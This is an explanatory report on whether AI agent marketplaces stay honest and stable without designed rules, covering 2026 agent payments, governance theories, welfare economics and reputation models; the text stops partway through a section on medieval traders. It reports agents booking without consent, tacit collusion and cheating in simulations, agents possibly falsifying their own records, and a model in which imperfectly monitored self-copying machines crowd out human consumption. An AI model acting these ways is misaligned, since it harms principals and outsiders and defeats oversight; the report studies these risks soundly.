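# Will AI agent economies regulate themselves without deliberate governance design?

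## What an agent economy is, and what it would mean for it to regulate itself

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and in 2026 those tasks include spending money. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. When many agents buy, sell and bargain with one another across linked markets, they form an agent economy. Researchers disagree about whether such an economy would stay honest, competitive and stable if nobody designed rules for it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what "regulate itself" means.

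*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) illustrates an agent economy with a hotel booking. Two people, here called Ana and Ben, each use an AI assistant to book the same room for the same date. Ana wants to be near the beach and needs a gym, while Ben cares more about public transport. Each assistant has information about its user's preferences and its own remaining tasks. The assistants bid for the room through a third agent that handles the booking. Ana's assistant gives way, and Ben's pays it for the concession in a currency that agents use among themselves. Ana's assistant later spends that money on a request that matters more to her.

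Suppose the room is worth $30 more to Ana than her next choice, and $80 more to Ben than his. If Ana would otherwise get the room, Ben could pay her any amount between $30 and $80 for it and both would be better off. Two strangers would be unlikely to find each other and bargain over such a sum, but the idea is attractive because two programs could do it in a moment at almost no cost.

In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat describes the principal as setting the goal and the boundaries, while the agent does the rest with more or less independence. Agents do overstep those boundaries. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions user complaints, including one about an agent that booked a hotel without consent. Better software might fix this kind of failure, which involves one person and one piece of software. Self-regulation concerns what happens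 between agents, and the question would remain even if every agent did exactly what its principal wanted.

### Agent trade in late 2026

Very little of today's agent trade looks like Ana and Ben's. An assistant such as Meta's Muse mostly goes to an ordinary shop and pays with its user's money through an ordinary payment system. Stripe, the payments company, says Muse can pay at more than a million businesses with the payment method a shopper has saved in Link, Stripe's digital wallet. At other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Visa similarly embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, so that the chatbot could buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa.

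A person usually still has to approve each purchase an AI agent makes. According to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet opened in November to a limited group of American subscribers, who confirm each purchase with, for example, a face scan or a fingerprint. Walmart announced the same default for its own shop, but customers there may let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. OpenAI plans to let users relax the controls later. Stripe plans the same for its agent wallet, which at launch required a person to review every request, according to its *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

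AI agents make a small share of online purchases. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) put their purchases over the busiest shopping week of the year at about $20 million. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) specifies that this figure covers only Link, which is one part of Stripe's agent business. Stripe processed $40 billion in the same period a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in two thousand, an undercount because it omits the rest of Stripe's agent business. A wider estimate from the consultancy Bain, reported in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), gives agents 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* cites a much larger Salesforce forecast of $75.8 billion in Cyber Week sales, but it counts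 sales that AI and agents "influenced", a much broader category than purchases an agent made.

Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through Stripe's agent wallet rose nearly eightyfold between early September and mid-November, though Stripe had not disclosed the starting amount. Travel and hotels made up more than 40% of spending in the latest week, so the hotel example is fairly realistic.

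Blockchain payments are probably the closest thing we have to programs paying programs. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites figures from the data firm Allium showing 68.3 million agent payments, worth a total of $3.7 million, in the third quarter of 2026. The average payment was about five cents, far too little for a purchase such as a hotel room. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that AI agent societies in the full sense do not exist yet. Evidence about how agent economies will behave therefore has to come mostly from experiments and from human markets that resemble them, and only a little from agent trade itself.

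### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues, who also call agent economies "sandbox economies", classify them by origin and permeability. People can build an agent economy intentionally, for instance to run safety experiments, or it can emerge as a side effect of many people adopting the technology. Permeability is how much events inside the agent economy affect the human economy and vice versa. The two dimensions vary independently. A test market in which agents trade play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues grant that an emergent, fully permeable economy is in practice the same as AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. A completely impermeable economy would be useless because people could not get anything from it, such as a hotel room.

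Today's agent trade is near the emergent and permeable corner. It is emergent because nobody designed the system as a whole, although Meta, OpenAI, Visa, Stripe and Walmart each carefully designed a part of it. It is permeable because agents spend real money on things like hotel rooms. Insulation also depends partly on how much economic activity passes through the agent economy, so its small size protects the wider economy somewhat. At 0.2% of online sales, even a total collapse of agent trade would barely register outside. Nobody planned this protection, and it shrinks as agent trade grows.

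No single company can set the level of permeability, because it results from thousands of separate decisions about which agents to admit and on what terms. Changing it on purpose requires many parties to act together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect the drift toward an open, unplanned agent economy to continue, and they argue from this that agent markets should be designed in advance.

A single scale from closed to open hides a lot, and Donnat proposes replacing it with six "gates" that can open and close separately: legal interfaces, financial infrastructure, digital infrastructure, physical infrastructure, access to scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and the labour market. These gates describe the present fairly well. The financial gate is open to agents that have a card with a narrow purpose and a person's approval. The digital gate differs from shop to shop.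 Walmart plans to let Muse in under its own rules, while Amazon has shut it out, though Digiday notes reports that Amazon may relent. The legal gate is nearly closed, because an agent's purchases bind the shopper. Under Target's terms, anything an agent buys for a customer counts as authorised by that customer.

Donnat treats the legal gate as coming first, because the other rules can't bind anyone until the law recognises them as a party to a bargain. The gates also interact, so access to payments matters much more for an agent that can earn its own income and buy its own computing power than for one that can do neither. Considering the gates together is a better way to judge a particular agent market than asking whether it is "open".

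### What a regulated market has to achieve

Whether a market regulates itself depends on what one demands of it. Four demands make a reasonable minimum.

Deals should be honest, meaning that the room exists, matches its description, and goes to Ben once he has paid. The usual obstacle is information asymmetry, where one party knows something important about the deal that the other cannot easily find out. For example, the hotel's agent may know about the building site next door, while Ben's agent has only the listing.

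Prices should be competitive, meaning close to what they would be if each hotel were trying to win guests from the others. If prices stay high because every hotel's pricing agent has learned not to undercut the others, they are not competitive, even if the hoteliers never spoke to each other.

The market should be stable. Prices may move sharply when a festival comes to town, but they should not collapse or soar just because thousands of agents reacted to one another within the same second.

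Trade should also do no large uncompensated harm to outsiders. An externality is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on people outside it. If Ben's agent books a flat for a noisy party, the neighbours lose a night's sleep, and neither Ben nor the landlord has to take that into account. The requirement covers only large harms because almost every trade inconveniences somebody a little, and only uncompensated ones because a harm that the traders pay for is different from one they ignore.

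This list omits equality. Few defenders of self-regulation claim that markets produce equality unaided, so it would be an odd standard for judging their case. Inequality is still a serious worry. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so a market could pass all four tests even if the best rooms went to the people with the best software.

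### Three meanings of "self-regulation"

In this report, the opposite of self-regulation is deliberate governance design, in which someone chooses rules in advance for a whole market and somebody is answerable for the result. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses one version, in which governments license agents and perhaps confine them to approved platforms or protocols. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes another, with explicit and enforceable constraints outside the agents, because it argues that instructions in a prompt do not bind an agent as an institution would. The claim that agent markets will not regulate themselves means that, without deliberate governance design, they will fail at least one of the four demands. The strength of this claim depends on which of three alternatives it rules out.

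**Spontaneous order** is regular behaviour that arises from many separate trades without anyone setting rules. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the idea central to his work. *Emergence* (2025), a study of emergence across several sciences, illustrates it with the price of bread in a city, which settles within a stable range even though the city has no policy on the price or on how many loaves its bakers should produce.

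A real city with no bread policy still has courts and food-safety law, so its bakers work under rules. Regular behaviour that nobody designed can also be harmful. Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which AI agents in competitive markets tacitly colluded and divided the market between them without explicit instructions. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) makes the related point that authority over who gets what can create lasting differences between agents even when their objectives are not explicitly unequal.

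The sceptical claim against spontaneous order is strong. Nothing in the mechanism steers it toward the four demands, and the neighbours' lost sleep does not enter into anyone's bargaining. But the claim does not hold for every market. People buy bread every few days, it costs little, and they learn most of what they need to know from one bite. Some agent markets may be like that.

**Private governance** consists of rules that participants, trade bodies or platforms make and enforce for their own reasons. Many such rules already exist. Walmart's rules deny agents access to card details, forbid them to change payment methods, and provide for blocking agents that disobey. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from logging in to accounts with customers' credentials.

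A shop that keeps agents out for its own reasons may be protecting its customers, its advertising income, or both. Retailers earn much higher margins on advertising than on goods, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) explains, and an agent does not buy on impulse. The sceptical claim is contested here because these rules exist and can be enforced. The remaining dispute is whether the interests of those who write the rules are close enough to those of buyers, rivals and outsiders.

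The line between private governance and deliberate design is not sharp. Walmart chose its rules in advance, but only for its own shop, and it is not accountable to anyone for online retail as a whole. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. People deliberately design a separation of powers, but the agents then propose, debate and vote on the operating rules, which is close to private governance. Each owner is answerable for their own agent, and the scheme relies on most owners being reasonable.

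**Conduct under existing law** is the third thing people have in mind. Contract, fraud and competition law predate AI agents, and firms already invoke older rules against them. When United Airlines barred outside assistants from tasks such as booking flights, it said that automated actions could violate federal aviation and transportation regulations. Whether a market whose participants behave well under such laws "regulates itself" is partly a matter of definition. Many economists who praise self-regulating markets take courts and property rights for granted. A critic who counts courts as regulation can agree with them about every fact of Ben's booking and still deny that the market governed itself. Lee and colleagues' terms also affect the answer, because they make shared rules part of the definition of an agent society. Under that definition, agents that deal with one another through ad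 hoc channels do not form a society.

Whether existing laws work for AI agents is a question of fact rather than definition. When an agent misreads its instructions and books the wrong room, somebody has to bear the loss. According to Inc. Russia, banks regard deciding who bears it as the main open problem. Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, make customers responsible for the agents they authorise. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that, without sound record-keeping, agents could erase or falsify their own records. A court that had to decide between Ana and Ben would then have very little evidence.

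## The argument that agent markets will fail, and the argument that they will correct themselves

The case that agent markets will fail without designed rules rests mainly on two works. The claims about speed and openness come from Tomašev and colleagues, and those about law and economic theory from *An Economy of AI Agents*. Neither work sets out one continuous proof, but their claims fit together like this:

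1. AI agents trade faster than people can oversee them.
2. Unless someone intervenes, the agent economy will grow up unplanned and open to the human economy, so its failures will spread.
3. No single party can change this course, because it results from many separate decisions.
4. Markets depend on legal institutions that settle who the parties are, what they did and who must pay. People built these institutions for people, and AI agents lack them.
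5. AI agents break the conditions under which competition turns self-interest to general advantage.
6. Therefore, without deliberate governance design, agent markets will fail to be honest, competitive, stable or harmless to outsiders.

The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. A fast, open market that nobody planned would do little harm if its trades were sound. Speed and openness explain why a failure would spread before anyone could stop it, but they don't explain the failure itself.

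### Speed, openness and the difficulty of changing course

Because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, Tomašev and colleagues expect that real-time human oversight will often be impossible and that guardrails must be in place beforehand. Their example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices lost about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. Tomašev and colleagues report the common view that trading algorithms triggered the crash. *An Economy of AI Agents* says only that they probably made it worse, and cites research on automated market makers, programs that stand ready to buy and sell, which could not take on enough risk to absorb a wave of selling. Even if the algorithms only worsened the crash, it still supports the claim about oversight, because people could not have corrected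 the programs within fifteen minutes.

Agents don't have to run at their own speed, and their overseer doesn't have to be a person, although the premise assumes both. A wallet that waits for its owner's face scan trades only as fast as the owner responds. Software can halt a market as fast as other software can trade in it, and stock exchanges already suspend trading automatically when prices move too far. It is harder to say whether anyone will keep agents slow when speed is profitable. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which users come to prefer ever faster bargaining because it gets them better deals. OpenAI's and Stripe's plans to relax their approval rules also suggest that agents will get faster.

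The premise about openness is easier to accept but supports the argument less. In an unplanned and fully open agent economy, agents join the human economy, with its courts, banks and consumer law. Such an economy would still have rules, so the argument also needs the claim that these rules do not work for agents.

The third premise describes a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain from a change that nobody can make alone. If shops, banks and AI companies find it too hard to coordinate on a safer arrangement, there is reason to doubt both that agent markets will regulate themselves and that anyone will manage to design rules for them. Governments exist partly to solve such problems, but they have more trouble making laws across borders than agents have trading across them.

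### Identity, records and liability

Trade depends on law. When Ben pays for a hotel room in advance, he relies on property law for the hotel's right to let it, contract law for the hotel's promise, and agency law if somebody else books for him. *An Economy of AI Agents* argues that all of this depends on knowing who people are. The state of Qin in China imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, a man needed registered citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court. A modern firm has to register with a state before it can sue or answer a suit there. Even private credit rating agencies need legal identities to attach their ratings to, and AI agents have no comparable system of identity.

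The premise depends on the agent itself having to be the legal party. If the law treats an agent's purchase as its principal's, as Target's terms do, then Ben's name, bank records and liability can serve for his agent too. But his liability may not cover acts that he neither ordered nor could have foreseen. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and ordinary agency law limits a principal's liability to what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. An agent told to book a room for under $200 can do little that its principal would not expect, but one told to make $1 million, an example in *An Economy of AI Agents*, can do a great deal. The premise is therefore weak for agents on narrow errands and strong for agents with broad goals, which is why some proposals would require agents to register or give them legal personality.

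It also leaves open who should supply the missing institutions. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that merchants kept records of past conduct and formed exclusive trading clubs long before the regulatory state existed, and that these practices did much to make the medieval commercial revolution possible. That history supports the idea that agent markets need institutions, but it does not show that a government has to design them.

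### The first welfare theorem

Economists' best-known formal reason for trusting competition is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the 1950s. In a competitive equilibrium, all buyers and sellers do the best they can for themselves at the going prices, and supply matches demand. The theorem states that this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain unless somebody else lost. For example, Ana would not end up with a room that Ben wanted more than his money if she would rather have the money.

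The theorem doesn't require traders to have good motives, but it does require other conditions. Traders must take prices as given, so none can be big enough to affect prices alone. They must know what they are buying and choose what they really prefer. Everything they care about must have a price, including a quiet night for the neighbours. If these conditions hold, they largely meet the demands for honest deals, competitive prices and no large uncompensated harm. They don't guarantee stability, because the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that trade will reach one or how wildly prices may swing on the way.

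*An Economy of AI Agents* focuses on the requirement that people choose what they prefer. Agents that research products and check prices remove some of the friction that separates real markets from the theorem's ideal one. But no one can spell out their preferences over every possible option. For example, Ben asks his assistant for a room near the station and forgets to say that he sleeps badly. If the assistant books a room above a bar, he gets a worse room than he could have had for the money, much as if he had made the mistake himself. When many assistants make such mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want.

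Such errors cancel out if each buyer has little influence on the price and if the errors are independent and average to zero. Suppose that 10,000 assistants each misjudge what a sea view is worth to their users, typically by $20 too much or too little. If the errors are independent, the average across the market will typically be off by only about 20 cents, which will barely affect what hotels can charge. If all 10,000 assistants run on one model that overvalues sea views by $20, the average error is the full $20, and hotels can charge more for those rooms. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes correlated errors as a real danger because firms can make many copies of the same agent.

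Agents' errors cancel out less when more agents in a market share a model and their users' instructions are more alike, which someone could check case by case. It is also fairer to compare agents with human buyers than with perfect ones. People follow fashions, trust the same star ratings and fall for the same advertisements, so their errors do not cancel out either.

### When machines make machines

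*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a much more drastic failure of the welfare theorem. Its model economy contains machines, electricity and a consumption good. Each machine lasts one round of production, and its software controls how its output is used. Software with the setting *h* first makes *h* copies of the machine, software included, and turns any remaining output into consumption goods. People cannot edit the software, but they control how much electricity each machine gets. The best setting is *h* = 1, where each machine replaces itself and people consume the rest.

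Suppose that copying errors produce a few mutant machines with *h* slightly above 1. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the mutants' price can fall to zero. Firms then give the mutants less electricity and gain nothing by making more of them, so the mutants fail to multiply and the welfare theorem holds. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart at all, mutants get as much electricity as the others and make more copies. In the only stable outcome, machines then make only machines and humans consume nothing.

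One might expect good but imperfect monitoring to give a good but imperfect result. It does not. In the intermediate case, buyers see how many copies a machine's maker produced, blurred by random noise that lies between −*a* and *a*. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + *a* looks innocent. A mutant gives an innocent reading with probability G(1 + *a* − *h*), where G(*x*) is the probability that the noise is at most *x*. Even if the market destroyed all the offspring of any machine with a suspicious reading, the mutants would multiply in each generation by at least

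*h* × G(1 + *a* − *h*).

At *h* = 1 this equals 1. When *h* is slightly above 1, the mutant's extra copies grow in proportion to its deviation, while the chance of a suspicious reading grows much more slowly, so the product rises above 1 and the mutants spread.

For example, if the noise peaks at zero and tapers evenly to nothing at 0.1 on either side, a mutant that makes 1.05 copies is detected one time in eight. Under the harshest treatment, its growth factor is 0.92, so it dies out. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies is detected one time in 200. Its growth factor under the same treatment is about 1.005, so its numbers double roughly every 140 generations.

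The result holds for any degree of precision short of perfection, but greater precision slows the change. With noise ten times smaller, the fastest-growing mutant in this example would need about 14,000 generations to double under the same treatment. Ely and Szentes prove which outcome is stable in the end, but not how long people would have to notice and change the system. The proof also requires noise that tapers off gradually. If the noise stopped abruptly, even a tiny deviation could be risky enough to hold the mutants back.

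Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested three ways to change the model. Rising production costs might slow the self-copying machines, better contracts might induce machines to serve people, and mutants might displace other machines instead of human consumption. Rising costs may help less than suggested, because the model's fixed supply of electricity already makes the number of machines level off, and people still consume nothing. Contracts would work only if machines responded to rewards, but the software in the model follows its setting whatever anyone offers.

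The assumption in Ely and Szentes's theorem that matters most for agent markets is that machines pass on their own software. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks's related argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans, points out that people now do the selecting, can look ahead, and may well choose docile and obedient systems even in a ruthless market. It grants that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Ely and Szentes count the use of AI to train AI as a present-day case of machines making machines, so their assumption is not purely fanciful. But the theorem applies to an economy in which agents shape their successors, and has little bearing on a market in which agents do tasks such as booking hotels.

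Simulations with AI agents support the argument that agent markets will fail. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) starts from the tendency of unconstrained, self-interested agents to cheat in repeated dilemmas until the gains from trade collapse. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) identifies two failures in simulated markets. Firms amplify price swings until the market collapses, and deceivers use Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a shared resource of limited capacity, such as a power supply. They often did worse than coin tosses, and the failure rate was higher with more capable agents. These results are evidence against purely spontaneous order, but they are weaker evidence against existing markets, because a simulation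 contains only the courts, banks and shop rules that its builders put into it.

### Dispersed knowledge and the correction of errors

The opposing case begins with an argument Friedrich Hayek published in 1945. Nobody could collect all the information that bears on the right price for a hotel room, such as how slow the lift is, whether a choir is coming to town, or whether a guest would walk ten minutes to save $15. Much of this knowledge is local, and people discover some of it only when they have to choose. They act on what they know, and their choices move the price. When the choir books forty rooms, the price rises and other travellers look elsewhere, even if they have never heard of the choir.

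Hayek also saw competition as a way of discovering things. A hotelier can't be sure that guests want a gym until somebody builds one. If it fills the rooms, others copy it, and if it doesn't, the owner loses money and stops. Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* describes profit and loss as the error correction in this process. By the same argument, a bad agent is another error that competition will correct. The assistant that books rooms above bars will lose users to one that asks how well they sleep, even if no regulator knows about the problem.

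Self-correction depends on users who notice the error and can switch, and on losses that fall on whoever caused it. Ben will notice the bar, but he may never notice that his assistant favours hotels that pay it a commission. The neighbours of a noisy party aren't anyone's customers, so profit and loss don't protect them.

The knowledge argument counts against central planning more than against rules that leave prices free to move. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) uses it to show that AI could not replace markets with a plan, because prices arise from competitive bidding and from entrepreneurs who test ideas, and so do not exist beforehand for a computer to gather. This is a good reason not to let a regulator set the price of hotel rooms, but a weak one for opposing a register of agents or a penalty for fraud. Most proposals for deliberate governance design are closer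 to these rules than to central planning. Tomašev and colleagues themselves want to use markets, and cite a study of traffic control in which decentralised competition was essential for the best overall result.

### Cheaper trade and its new costs

Agents may also make markets work better. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect them to dramatically cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent can compare thousands of options and read every review, while a person looks at only a few. It could start negotiating in January 2026 for a house to rent in the summer of 2027, and run many such negotiations at once, because they use computing power rather than a person's time.

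The gain should be largest where firms profit from human weakness. Many people choose phone contracts that do not suit their usage, and firms earn money from the mismatch. An agent that calculates the likely bill would avoid this mistake, and it should also be harder to sway with uninformative advertising. If enough demand then moves to better products, firms' incentives shift from improving their marketing to improving what they sell. The self-correction argument is most persuasive here because the agents strengthen the process that is supposed to remove errors.

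But easier trade also causes problems, and Shahidi and colleagues give them nearly equal attention. When an application takes no effort to write, employers get so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. The market becomes congested even though each applicant acts sensibly. Firms may also respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare. Price dispersion, the sale of similar goods at different prices, largely persisted after the internet made comparison easy, although many economists had predicted it would end. Agents might even increase it by matching people to products that suit them so closely that they won't accept substitutes. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

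Easy bargaining has a further weakness because principals can choose their agents' temperaments. A principal usually does better with a negotiator that is in no hurry to agree. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns of a race to the bottom if everyone chooses such negotiators. In the hotel example, Ben's gain from getting the room exceeds Ana's loss by $50. If each of them tells an assistant to hold out for at least $40 of that, there is no deal, and the whole $50 is lost.

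In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Imas and Krishnan test congestion in a simulated market for services such as home repairs. Agents initially helped because they could infer what customers wanted from a few paragraphs of free text. But when the researchers gave every customer an agent, requests to providers rose fivefold, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. A price mechanism recovered most of the loss. With 100 customers and 100 providers, there are 10,000 possible conversations, but only 200 parties need to look at a price.

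Knowledge Problem presents this as a vindication of Hayek, and it does vindicate him on the value of prices. But Imas and Krishnan added the prices themselves, having found in an earlier simulation that agents did not form markets spontaneously. In the research that the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes, agents coordinated on tasks under a few simple market-like rules with no central controller, and performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design, such as the auction. Both results favour light rules over either central control or no rules.

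These arguments do not settle who has to make the rules. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, introduced a feature that lets site owners charge AI agents for access. Cloudflare put a price on congestion because the agents were burdening its customers. A private firm can therefore do what Imas and Krishnan did in their simulation, at least where one firm stands between the agents and the people they burden.

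### Dissent among defenders of free markets

Some of Hayek's admirers think agents will destroy what he valued in markets. The Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, published *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* in Mises Wire. The article argues that a shopper who pays $12 rather than walk to a competitor reveals something no program could have extracted beforehand, while two agents with fixed instructions only work out what those instructions already implied. On this view, agent trade resembles central planning, with principals' objectives in place of production targets.

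The comparison goes too far. Ana's and Ben's assistants may each have a figure for what the room is worth to their own user, but neither has the other's figure, and the hotel has neither. If they settle on $55, everyone else in the market learns something new. The objection is stronger for things nobody has yet thought of wanting. The economist Israel Kirzner called the ability to notice such opportunities entrepreneurial alertness, and Mises Wire argues that no one can write it into an objective. People could still notice opportunities themselves and send agents to act on them, as long as they stay attentive.

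Mises Wire also argues that sellers will exploit agents' fixed criteria. If a purchasing agent ranks suppliers by price, rating and delivery time, a seller may find it cheaper to manipulate its rating than to improve its product. A human buyer eventually notices, but an agent may keep using the same score. The main evidence is digital advertising, where programs have bought from programs for over a decade. The essay's fraud figures are hard to reconcile, since it puts annual losses at more than $41.4 billion in a trillion-dollar market, or about 4%, but also says that fraud consumes 20% to 30% of spending. Even the lower share shows that losses do not always end a known form of cheating. The essay's distrust of agents leads to a call for more regulation, through human approval for important exchanges and broader antitrust law.

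Knowledge Problem takes a position between the optimists and Mises Wire. It argues that agents move the problem of dispersed knowledge into the relationship between agent and principal rather than abolishing it. People often learn what they want by seeing what they got. Ben, for example, discovers that quiet matters to him when he wakes at two in the morning, and he changes his instructions. Discovery continues as long as principals see the results and can correct them, so the terms of delegation become very important: what an agent may do unasked, what records it keeps, and who can overrule it. When agents make trading cheap, the costs of specifying goals and monitoring the agents limit trade instead. Knowledge Problem concludes that institutions matter more in an agent economy than before, and *An Economy of AI Agents* makes a similar point from the other side of the debate.

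### Six questions that decide a case

Advocates of governance design want to keep markets, and the more careful defenders of markets rely on institutions. The two sides still disagree mostly about factual questions, whose answers can differ between agent markets.

1. Does cheating cost an agent its future business? Losses discipline a cheat only if trading partners can recognise the same agent, or its principal, the next time. Missing identities and records do the most damage here.
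2. Can buyers judge what they are offered? Competition corrects only those errors that somebody notices. A noisy room is obvious by morning, but a customer may never learn that a repair was unnecessary.
3. Does competition produce fair and stable prices? Shared models can make errors pile up instead of cancelling out, and pricing agents may fall into tacit collusion, which keeps prices high without any agreement or message between sellers.
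4. Are harms to outsiders paid for or prevented? Cheap bargaining might bring the neighbours into the deal, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, or it might only multiply the deals made at their expense.
5. Can participants make and enforce their own rules? Medieval merchants managed it in clubs whose members had names and something to lose by expulsion. Agents can be anonymous, numerous and easy to replace.
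6. Will platforms and payment networks do the governing? They can check identities, charge for congestion and shut out cheats, but they will do so for their own reasons, and buyers, rivals and outsiders may want something different.

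## Does cheating cost an agent its future business?

A hotel that takes Ben's money and gives his room to someone else gains once and loses Ben as a customer. If other travellers hear about it, the hotel loses them too. The prospect of losing business can keep a seller honest without a regulator, and a short calculation shows when that prospect is enough.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an AI agent lets holiday flats for its principal, one booking per round. Honest trade earns $10 a round. Taking payment for a flat that doesn't exist earns $50 once, after which nobody deals with the agent again. The choice depends on how much future profit is worth today. The continuation weight, written δ, is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if the seller is impatient or may soon stop trading. Honest trade is then worth

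10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays if this sum is at least $50, which requires δ ≥ 0.8. Staying honest is worth $100 to a seller with a δ of 0.9, which is more than the $50 it would get by cheating. At a δ of 0.5, staying honest is worth only $20, so the seller does better by cheating.

The calculation assumes that every buyer hears of the fraud before the next round. If the news takes *L* rounds to spread, the seller can cheat *L* times first, and honesty pays only if δ raised to the power *L* is at least 0.8. For a delay of five rounds, δ must be at least about 0.96.

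AI agents trade much faster than people, but this makes them more honest only if word about cheats also spreads faster. When rounds last a minute instead of a day, δ is very close to 1, since a seller who is trading now will almost certainly be trading a minute later. But if the news still takes as long to spread, that delay covers many more rounds, and the two effects cancel out.

The argument also holds only if traders don't know when trade will end. If everyone knows that trade stops after round ten, a seller has no future business to lose by cheating in round ten. Buyers who foresee this won't buy in that round, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating in round nine either, and so on back to the first round.

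### The price of a new name

So far the cheat has had to leave the market. Suppose it can instead return under a new identity that costs *F* and that buyers trust as much as the old one. Cheating now earns $40 more than honest trade in this round and costs *F* in the next, which is worth δ*F* today. Honesty pays only if

δ*F* ≥ 40, or *F* ≥ 40/δ.

At a δ of 0.9, a new identity has to cost about $44 to deter cheating. Even a very patient seller, with a δ close to 1, will cheat if a new identity costs less than $40. Repeat dealing therefore doesn't deter cheating when identities are cheap, because a seller that cheats can keep its future business by taking a new identity.

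A fraudster can also run many identities at once (a Sybil attack). It can drop one name and keep selling under the others, crowd honest sellers out of a buyer's search results, or write itself good reviews. A person running a hundred shops would have to answer a hundred sets of messages, which software can do cheaply.

Even when registering a new name is free, buyers can make starting over expensive by treating newcomers worse. Suppose they trust new sellers only with small bookings that earn $2 a round and leave little to steal. Over eight such rounds, at a δ of 0.9, a newcomer earns about $46 less in present value than an established seller. A seller who expects to lose that much again has no reason to cheat and start over.

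Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this "paying dues" and prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in their model. A large population of players meets in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. In each round a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. The best the population can then do is to let veterans cheat newcomers some of the time. The average payoff per round falls from almost 1, which fixed names would allow, to about

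1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this is about 0.95. A 5% loss seems tolerable, but it is small partly because cheats gain so little in the model. In the holiday flats example, the dues take nearly half of the $100 that honest trade is worth. Honest newcomers have to pay them too, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

A market could treat newcomers more kindly by distrusting them only after somebody has cheated. Friedman and Resnick show that this works if nobody ever makes a mistake or causes trouble for fun. In a large market, somebody does one or the other in almost every round, so newcomers are almost always distrusted.

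An entry fee raises *F* more directly, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats keeps out poor and occasional traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer a free identity that can't be replaced. An intermediary issues each person one identity per market, using encryption to certify it without learning which identity the person received. Traders can then stay anonymous while building a record they can't discard.

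For AI agents, a limit of one identity per person would have to mean one per principal, because a principal can start as many agents as it likes. Somebody would have to check who the principals are and refuse them a second identity. A private company could do this, but separate trades between agents would not create such a check.

### Merchants who could not change their names

The best-known historical case for reputation concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt would send goods to an agent in Sicily or Tunisia but could not watch the sale, so the agent could keep the goods or lie about the price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that these agents stayed honest because the traders formed a "coalition" and shared news of misconduct, so an agent who cheated one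 merchant could expect to lose the business of the others.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, uses a game-theoretic model to explain why merchants would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future business to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to avoid him, as long as each expects the others to do the same.

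The evidence comes from papers that traders left in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader suspected of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money, complains in one letter that a former associate is ashamed to receive his letters, and in another that nobody will go into business with him. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him.

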